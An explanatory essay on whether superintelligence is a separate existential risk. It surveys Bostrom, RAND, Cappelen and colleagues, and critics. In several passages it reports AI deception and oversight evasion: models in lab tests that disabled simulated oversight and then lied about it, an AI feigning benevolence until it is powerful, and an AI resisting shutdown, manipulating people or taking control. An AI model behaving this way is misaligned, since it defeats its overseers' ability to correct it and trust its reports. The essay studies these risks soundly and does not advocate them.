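# Superintelligence as a Separate Existential Risk: Other Catastrophes, Timing and Human Enhancement

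## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, many leading AI companies aim to build one in the coming decade. Some writers hold that building one could end humanity, and that this danger is separate from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids because a civilisation that survives all of those will still have to face it. One common reply is that superintelligence is too far off to matter now. Another is that humans may first raise their own intelligence, by genetic, pharmacological or electronic means, and so be better equipped to deal with it.

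### Existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" gets its usual meaning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A global risk is "endurable" if humanity could recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and "terminal" if it would kill everyone or cripple them for good. Existential risks are the global, terminal ones. Their bad outcome, an existential catastrophe, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential.

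Whether a catastrophe is existential depends more on whether humanity can recover than on how many people die. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable, though either would be horrible. An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. One of Bostrom's cases is a world government, run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt and permanently stops technological progress. People would go on living under it, perhaps for a very long time.

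Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided these catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate, never getting near the limits of what technology can do. It may reach those limits in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach them in good shape and then ruin its prospects. To explain why permanence matters, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only total extinction also removes everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake if a billion people could live on Earth for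 another billion years. This number won't matter to a reader who gives no weight to people who would otherwise never exist, but that reader can still think extinction terrible for the people it kills.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, so our descendants could change beyond recognition without that being a catastrophe. But a superintelligence built on Earth would seem to be Earth-originating intelligent life too. If it killed every human and survived, the case for calling that a catastrophe would rest mainly on the lost potential, that is, on the machine's future being worth much less than ours. That case is easy to make if the machine does nothing except calculate, but harder if it is a wise and kind successor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists this among the places where a critic might resist the argument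 from AI.

Whether something counts as a "risk" in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom classes the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because people then worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physics later showed this to be impossible. Someone can therefore call superintelligence an existential risk without predicting doom, and a good outcome would not make them wrong.

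### Superintelligence and AGI

Definitions of superintelligence all require AI to outperform humans across a wide range of cognitive work, but they differ on how wide the range and how large the advantage must be. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) requires a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) requires only that AI be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute requires only that AI "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Vastly" could mean a much larger advantage than "significantly", so two people who give different dates for superintelligence may not be disagreeing. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous depends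 on the stronger reading, in which AI's advantage is large enough for human opposition to fail.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make this measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they break into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence testing, each worth 10% of a total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have overtaken both, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven an AI's abilities can be. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. So AI may never go through a stage where it equals a human in every ability. A system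 could be far beyond us in some abilities while still failing the test for AGI, and it might be dangerous before it qualified as either AGI or superintelligence.

Some researchers object to the whole notion of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which makes humans a poor standard for generality. This seems a fair criticism of the word, but it does little to weaken the argument for danger, which requires a machine that plans and invents better than people, whether or not it is general in a stricter sense.

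### The argument for danger

The argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine what the ends should be. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Kantians have long held the opposing view that a more rational being would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. Bostrom replies that even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis establishes only that high intelligence can be combined with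 bad goals. It does not rule out machines that understand morality better and act on it, and it leaves open which goals real training methods will produce.

Most goals, though, make the same few things useful. An agent that wants something in the future will do better if it still exists by then, still wants the same thing, and has plenty of resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It applies even to goals that look modest. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again, and if checking has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop. To such an agent, humans are possible threats and usable matter. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the danger to indifference rather than hatred, since people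 need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses for those resources. Bostrom allows that grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot expand easily or that has rivals as strong as itself.

People find and fix faults in ordinary machinery, but an agent with the wrong goals has a reason to stop them from fixing it. If it is far more capable than its makers, it will probably succeed. It may also give no warning, since Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Its makers would then have to get its goals right beforehand, without the usual chance to learn from failure.

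Misalignment means that an AI has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. Some writers define it by behaviour instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes it as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. Misalignment can arise because the goal people specify is a poor substitute for the one they intend. In one experiment described in the report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Misalignment can also arise because a system learns the wrong goal from correct examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

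Neither of those failures threatens anybody, as critics point out. Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but harmless. He also thinks the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seize power" is much weaker than it looks. Money would help most of us with most of our aims, but most of us would not rob a bank, because we care about other things as well. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not by itself show that shutting an AI down would be catastrophically difficult.

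Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the convergence idea. Tarsney models an agent whose goals are unknown as one with randomly generated preferences over outcomes, and finds that power is generally useful to such an agent. But many choices cannot be ranked by how much power they offer until one knows what the agent wants, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This weakens the argument for ordinary AI systems but leaves it stronger for superintelligence, the case in dispute.

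Experiments have not settled the matter. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible should give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it rejected the idea on sensible moral grounds. But a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what a far more capable model would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Those instructions were leading, and the report did not find that models consistently show such abilities in everyday use. It also says that experts disagree widely. Some think extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

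### Where the claim comes from

The central idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this proviso, including the one on organism.earth's page of Good's sayings. The same page quotes Good as saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

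In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the idea's most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among causes of sudden extinction, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear holocaust and above engineered disease, but warned that the order was rough. The paper also contains what is probably the earliest clear hint of the claim discussed here, when Bostrom writes that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Bostrom concluded that an early arrival was desirable because superintelligence would help with other risks, such as nanotechnology, while getting nanotechnology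 first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Many people who now stress the danger want the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's statement, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

The popular version is blunter. In 2019 the journalist Bryan Walsh published *End Times*, a book about existential threats, and Literary Hub ran an extract under the headline *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*. Walsh is more careful than that headline. He writes that nobody knows when superintelligence will come and grants that it may be impossible. He also partly reverses the headline, warning that one of the other threats will get us eventually unless we become much wiser, and hoping that safe AI might help.

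### The four propositions

The dispute involves four separate propositions, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. **The risk from superintelligence differs in kind from other existential risks.** This has to mean more than that the risk is larger. The obvious candidate for the difference is that a superintelligence would pursue goals and respond to our defences, which an asteroid does not.
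2. **Surviving other catastrophes does not remove it.** Someone could think an engineered plague every bit as bad as a hostile machine and still believe this, since ending the danger of plague would leave the machine unbuilt and its problems unsolved. Much depends on whether the danger builds up year by year or comes once, at the moment of transition.
3. **Superintelligence is too distant to matter now.** Walsh quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The proposition joins a forecast to a judgement about priorities, and the forecast could be right while the judgement is wrong.
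4. **Human enhancement may come first and change the problem.** This too has two parts. Enhancement would have to arrive in time, and the people it produced would have to be better at making superintelligence safe, or at deciding not to build it, than they were at building it sooner.

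## Whether superintelligence differs in kind from other existential risks

Lists of threats to humanity usually put AI alongside the others. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, groups it with nuclear weapons and engineered biology as a powerful technology of our own making. Superintelligence differs in kind only if it has a feature that the other threats lack altogether and that changes which defences work. If the others have the same feature to a lesser extent, the difference is one of degree. Six features come up repeatedly in the debate, and each can be tested by comparing superintelligence with a large asteroid, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic.

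### It adapts to our defences

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours would have a reason to look for gaps in anything we built to stop it. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, treat this "control problem" as the danger that is new with AI. They think the other two dangers they discuss, arms races and the use of AI in weapons, have a good deal in common with those posed by older technologies such as the atomic bomb.

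Vold and Harris set out a four-premise argument that someone could build an AI that threatens our existence. Two of the premises rest on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The other two are that someone could build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, and that we might be unable to control it. The argument concludes only that such a threat is possible, and Vold and Harris themselves rate the probability as very low. They say it depends on assumptions about an advanced AI's motives and about how much it could change the physical world. The premise about control relies on a comparison with gorillas, whose future now depends more on humans than on gorillas because humans are more intelligent. Our position is a little better than theirs, because gorillas did not design humans, whereas we get to choose an AI's initial goals and what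 equipment it can use.

Nuclear war is a harder test than the asteroid because the governments that own the warheads adapt, and they have spent decades looking for ways round each other's defences. A terrorist with a pathogen can change plans when a border closes, and the pathogen itself evolves, though without foresight. Humanity therefore already faces adaptive opponents, but the human ones are about as clever as the people defending against them, and deterrence works because most of them want to stay alive. A superintelligence might want to stay alive too, but we could deter it only with a threat it couldn't remove. The difference is one of degree if human defenders could still beat an AI, and one of kind only if no group of them could, as the stronger definitions of superintelligence suggest.

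### Refuges give less protection

People survive most disasters by being away from them. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of us would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Bunkers and remote islands are useful because most hazards fade, so the survivors mainly have to wait. Dust from an asteroid settles, fallout decays, and a pathogen dies out when it runs out of hosts.

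Waiting doesn't help against a threat that persists and searches for survivors. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a story of escape, in which AI takes over the Earth and people live on in a Mars colony, on ships that keep fleeing, or on a planet where AI systems break down. They suggest that competition for resources might ease as more worlds were settled, so that the AI systems would be content to leave us a region of space. But then we would survive because the AI systems had no interest in killing us. Cappelen and colleagues discuss escape as a version of the story in which AI has no overall desire to destroy humanity, which seems right. Distance would delay a hostile superintelligence but offer little other protection.

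Still, a hazard can reach everyone without hunting them. Vold and Harris mention a burst of gamma rays striking the whole planet. The harm in their AI scenarios is also mostly a side effect. In one, which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to reverse ocean acidification uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A refuge with its own air supply might survive that, as it might survive an asteroid. A hostile AI would also pursue survivors, but so would a human regime bent on genocide. Pursuit therefore distinguishes AI from asteroids and pandemics, but not from a war whose winner wants everyone dead. It is also hardly a separate feature, since it follows from AI being a lasting adversary.

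### There may be no second attempt

No existential catastrophe allows a second attempt, so the claim about AI has to be that it gives us fewer chances to learn from smaller failures first. Small asteroids hit the Earth without doing much harm, and astronomers learn from them. We learned about quarantine and vaccines from ordinary epidemics before anyone could engineer a worse disease. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) describes this as humanity's usual strategy of allowing innovation and dealing with problems as they arise. Nielsen thinks it has worked for thousands of innovations and will work for AI in the short term, but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability. Experts can miss such jumps completely. Admiral William Leahy, for example, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

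AI does give us some smaller accidents to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban on dangerous AI research, provided that an AI clearly caused the accident and that a small change to the system could not have prevented it. They expect people to be tempted to blame human error instead. Accidents with weak systems may also teach us little about strong ones, because they involve AIs that we can correct, and we may not be able to correct strong ones.

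The same worry applies to other risks, though. Nobody has rehearsed a full nuclear exchange, and natural epidemics may be a poor guide to an engineered pathogen. Superintelligence seems to differ from these risks in degree rather than kind, and perhaps not by much from nuclear war.

### People profit from building it, and it might protect them

In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence differs from other existential risks partly because of the money behind it. A significant fraction of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable, they write, while investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and private companies are not competing to build larger nuclear weapons. They compare the situation to a world where nuclear power stations become more profitable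 the more their owners enrich the uranium, but enriching it past some unknown level would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In this analogy, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, each saying it would rather take part than watch.

The description of the incentives is hard to dispute. Cappelen and colleagues add that each developer stands to collect the rewards of success while everyone shares the risk, so developers might fail to stop even if they all agreed about the danger. But other hazards create similar incentives. Oil companies profit from a product that heats the planet, and the biotechnology industry pays for knowledge that an attacker could misuse. The unusual part of the analogy is that nobody knows the threshold. With real uranium, inspectors know roughly what enrichment a weapon needs and can measure it. If researchers could draw the line between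 safe and unsafe AI as reliably, superintelligence would look much more like nuclear technology. For now, the difference is one of degree, but it is large because of the sums involved.

Superintelligence might also remove other existential risks. Cappelen and colleagues accept that sophisticated AI could make destruction by other means less likely while adding a new danger. Biotechnology, unlike an asteroid, can also protect people, since the skills that could produce a plague also produce vaccines. Some strategists likewise credit nuclear weapons with preventing wars between great powers. Superintelligence would differ from these technologies in how much harm it might prevent, but that difference matters more for deciding when to build it than for deciding what sort of risk it is.

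### It may leave a successor

An asteroid, plague or nuclear winter that killed everyone would leave nobody in our place, at least until evolution produced another intelligent species. A superintelligence could remain after killing everyone, with our knowledge, our factories and its own plans. This is the clearest difference in kind among the six features, and it complicates the definition of an existential catastrophe.

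Suppose that machines kill all humans, then spread through the galaxy and live happier lives than ours for billions of years. They are conscious, care for one another, make music and do mathematics, and their existence is valuable in itself. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, the machines count as Earth-originating intelligent life, so such life has survived, and its potential may even have grown. Read literally, the definition implies that the murder of eight billion people was not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 version refers to the potential for "desirable" development, but it has the same implication if the machines' lives really are good.

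One response is to change the definition. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that Bostrom's wording is broader than "humanity" and uses "humanity" instead, partly because most writing on AI risk does. This gives the answer most people want here, but if people gradually and willingly moved their minds into computers, a definition tied to the human species might class the result as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, count a merger of humans with AI as a possible way for humanity to survive. They also quote Richard Posner's remark that we think of early hominids as having become extinct, not as having become us.

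Another response uses a different part of Bostrom's account. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that Bostrom defines the term in a couple of ways. Besides the sentence about intelligent life, Bostrom gives a grid, where an existential risk is one that is terminal in intensity and affects all future generations as well as the present one. The machines' takeover is certainly terminal for every human generation. But the grid covers all the generations that could come to exist, and it is unclear whether these include the machines' descendants. If they do, the original problem returns.

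It seems better to accept what the definition implies but deny that it settles the moral question. Bostrom's category already excludes horrors from which humanity could recover, so an event can fall outside it and still be intolerable. Someone who gives no weight to beings who would otherwise never exist will find no consolation in a machine successor, while someone who cares only about the total value of the future may think the machines make up for almost everything. Most of us probably hold a view somewhere in between.

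The case is also unlikely, though conceivable. If a machine killed billions of people for their resources, that would be strong evidence that it lacked the values of a wise and kind successor. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since human societies founded on conquest have had descendants whose lives were well worth living. A good successor would more plausibly arrive by agreement, with people gradually handing over authority. Even then, the machines might behave as though they had rich inner lives but experience nothing. Anyone who thinks that value requires experience would regard their galaxy as empty of value, yet the people who brought it about could die believing they had succeeded.

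AI is also a poor explanation for why we see no alien civilisations. According to the "Great Filter" hypothesis, something destroys most advanced civilisations before they can colonise much of space, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI risk may be relevant to it. Nuclear war would serve as such a filter because it leaves nobody to colonise space, but an AI that replaced its makers could do so itself. If almost any goal makes matter and energy useful, the AI should spread at least as readily as its makers would have, and we should see signs of the machines even if the aliens were gone.

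We see no sign of alien civilisations or their AIs spreading through space. AI could be the filter that prevents this only if it usually destroyed its makers and then failed to spread itself, perhaps because it couldn't keep its power stations running or because its goals gave it no reason to leave its planet. This would have to happen nearly every time, since a single exception might fill a galaxy. The empty sky is therefore little evidence that AI destroys civilisations. It also gives little reassurance that AI is safe, because civilisations may be rare or may usually perish before they can build such machines.

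### Familiar weapons

The most serious objection to treating superintelligence as different in kind is that it would cause harm through familiar means. If an AI started a pandemic, people would die of a disease, and defenses against disease would protect us from the AI.

In a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They looked for a counterexample in three threats that an AI might exploit: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

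Nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, because some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, though a deliberate effort to heat the planet much further could leave nowhere habitable. The team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. They also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed.

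Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause, and that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. This weakens the original hypothesis more than the article's sceptical tone suggests. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic monitoring, all of which would help whether or not an AI was involved.

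The study supports the objection by showing how much physical work extinction would take. But one of its four requirements is that the AI has the objective of causing extinction, which could not happen by accident in RAND's scenarios. The standard argument doesn't require that objective, because people die when a machine uses what they live on for something else. Another requirement is the ability to keep operating after society collapses, which no warhead or virus has. RAND's analysis therefore shows that AI differs from familiar threats in how it could deal with the last survivors.

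In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that a future AI would not be restricted to the three methods RAND examined, and that people cannot expect to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than they are. This is true, but the same objection would apply to any reassuring study, however good. The stronger argument is that taking control requires much less killing than extinction does. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by the Observatory's figures killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

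The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI would need some comparable way of making people obey, and the Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative. Even so, RAND measured the difficulty of killing everyone, not of depriving everyone of the power to resist. Writers also disagree about whether losing that power would be an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues leave out cases in which AI governs us but allows a good deal of freedom in private life. Bostrom's definition could include them if the arrangement were permanent and drastically limited what humanity could become.

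In Nielsen's view, the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. Nielsen worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Human scientists might take centuries to find one, or never find one, but a superintelligence could find it quickly and put it within reach of many more people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and its attacks killed dozens. AI could supply the competence that such groups have mostly lacked. Making AI obedient would not solve this problem, and Nielsen thinks it could make matters worse by speeding up commercial development.

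Nielsen accepts that this is a worry about scientific ingenuity in general. So a large part of the danger from superintelligence may be an old danger that arrives faster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists current fears, including people using AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Human misuse of AI belongs with terrorism and war, so the case for a difference in kind has to rest on the autonomous systems. Defences such as pandemic surveillance are still worth having against those systems, but an adversary that can choose among weapons will choose the one we haven't prepared for.

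### Sudden and gradual routes

AI might also cause a catastrophe without attacking anyone. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. An accumulative catastrophe requires no superintelligence and builds up from smaller disruptions. Each disruption is survivable, but they weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

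Kasirzadeh illustrates the gradual route to catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system plans the collapse. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals exploit household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

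The two routes call for different defences. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls on advanced AI, like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would each monitor one part of society and share what they found, as financial regulators watch for trouble that could bring down the whole system. A critic may object that the gradual route is too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and is missing from simple stories like the paperclip maximiser, in which a superintelligence turns everything into paperclips.

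A more damaging objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, which it would have to be to count as existential. Vermeer's point about how few survivors humanity needs is a reason to doubt that it would be.

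Accumulative risk therefore looks like a familiar sort of danger with a new cause. Kasirzadeh's comparison to climate change and the build-up of nuclear weapons seems apt. The claim that superintelligence is a different kind of risk should rest on the decisive route. The gradual route still matters, because a society that had lost trust and working institutions would be poorly placed to control a superintelligence.

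### The charge of distraction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, denies that extinction by AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. Governments and researchers can take on only so many problems at once. The essay does not call for an end to research on existential risk.

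Richards and colleagues base this partly on biology. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the environment, and that AI is not doing any of these to us. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if everything from mining to chip-making ran without human labour, and each step towards such an economy would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

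This is a good argument about the present, and it agrees with RAND's view that an AI would have to carry on without human support. But the dependence may not last. Companies have many reasons to automate those industries, and a patient AI would have a reason to cooperate until they finished. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI would manipulate people into building what it needed. They recommend training and software like those now used against phishing, which seems a weak defence against a superintelligence. A checkpoint also works only if people are willing to stop there, and they will have a large profit motive to continue.

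Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that superintelligence is a distraction by saying that several threats can be real at once, and that nuclear war and bioterrorism shouldn't be ignored either. This is fair, but it doesn't help divide a limited budget. Their point about investment, that people are spending billions of dollars to bring superintelligence closer, better explains why they put it near the top. Richards and colleagues compare superintelligence to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which society spends little because it is improbable, but nobody is investing billions to make an asteroid strike more likely.

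The two sides also disagree about the probability. Richards and colleagues liken the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs how unlikely it is. This would be a good criticism of someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These are personal guesses and may be far too high, but the people who make them aren't relying on infinite stakes.

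Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a milder version of the complaint. It accepts that the danger will eventually need to be addressed but ranks it below more urgent harms because general intelligence seemed remote, partly because AI agents were nowhere near matching an ordinary human technician at AI research. Agents now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so that ranking needs a different defence. Richards and colleagues claim that talk of extinction takes attention from other harms, but they do not measure this, and they concede that such talk can make the public and policymakers more aware of AI safety. If Kasirzadeh's account of gradual collapse is right, some work on present harms would also reduce existential risk.

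### Which defences are peculiar to AI

If superintelligence were a wholly different kind of risk, it should require different defences. Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to check this. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways a premise could fail and treat each as a layer of safety, so that humanity survives if any one layer holds.

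In a **technical plateau**, the science proves too difficult for anyone to build an AI powerful enough to threaten us. Cappelen and colleagues think the recent pace of progress, and the talent and money behind it, count against this outcome. They also note that millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be dangerous even without superintelligence. This layer of protection has an equivalent in biology, since some of the pathogens people fear may be impossible to make. It failed for nuclear weapons in 1945, when the first bombs were built.

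In the "cultural plateau" scenario, humanity bans the dangerous research. This would mostly be ordinary arms control, applied to a much more profitable technology. A ban would be difficult because people disagree about the danger, the benefits are tempting, and no competitor can safely stop alone. International agreements against chemical weapons face similar problems. Large AI models need scarce, specialised chips, which could be controlled in the way fissile material is controlled to limit nuclear weapons. Nielsen gives a recent precedent from biology, in which scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, published a warning and publicly gave up the work. Cappelen and colleagues mention one route to a ban that has no parallel elsewhere, in which AI systems themselves persuade us to stop.

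**Alignment** means that powerful AI exists but has no goal that would lead it to destroy us. This defence is unique to AI, because an asteroid or a virus has no goals to shape. The nearest equivalent for nuclear war is diplomacy, but diplomats negotiate with people whose motives they broadly share, and they don't design those people as developers design an AI. Alignment in this sense doesn't require an AI to love us, since one that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave us alone.

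But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we would leave such an AI alone or stop building others. Developers want systems that do useful work, so if the first superintelligences left for space, companies would build others that stayed. Useful systems will serve some people against others, compete for resources, and have reasons to resist our control. Cappelen and colleagues also have little faith in current training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer.

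In the oversight scenario, powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable it. Early-warning systems and disease surveillance play a similar role for other threats. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety methods nearly always depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small chances of failure add up over thousands of years. Danger will also sometimes increase faster than safety, and if oversight does work, developers will take advantage of it to build more powerful systems. All of these arguments could apply to nuclear weapons as well. AI is peculiar because it may understand its observers better than they understand it, whereas a virus can escape detection but cannot work out what the laboratory is testing for.

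So two of the four defences against AI also apply to other dangerous technologies, a third partly does, and the fourth is almost unique to AI. This fits the earlier comparisons fairly well. The familiar tools apply to AI as a product that people choose to make, but mostly not to AI as an agent with goals.

Cappelen and colleagues also use the layers to estimate the chance of destruction. Let *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* be the probabilities that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. The chance that humanity does not survive is then

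(1 − *T*) × (1 − *C*) × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *O*).

They work through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
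| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. The formula doesn't quite support this. Someone who gave each layer a 70% chance of working would put the risk at 0.81%, and 70% isn't unreasonably confident. But a 0.81% risk may still be significant when the outcome is the end of humanity.

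The harder problem is that each estimate has to assume that the earlier layers have failed. If superintelligence proved feasible and no government managed to stop it, companies would probably be racing one another, with little time for alignment or oversight, the layers most specific to AI. Someone who gives alignment and oversight each a 50% chance of working today should probably give them a lower chance in that scenario.

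## Why surviving other catastrophes would leave this risk in place

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever else happens. Whether he is right depends on how the danger builds up over time, and writers on existential risk distinguish two patterns.

### State risk and step risk

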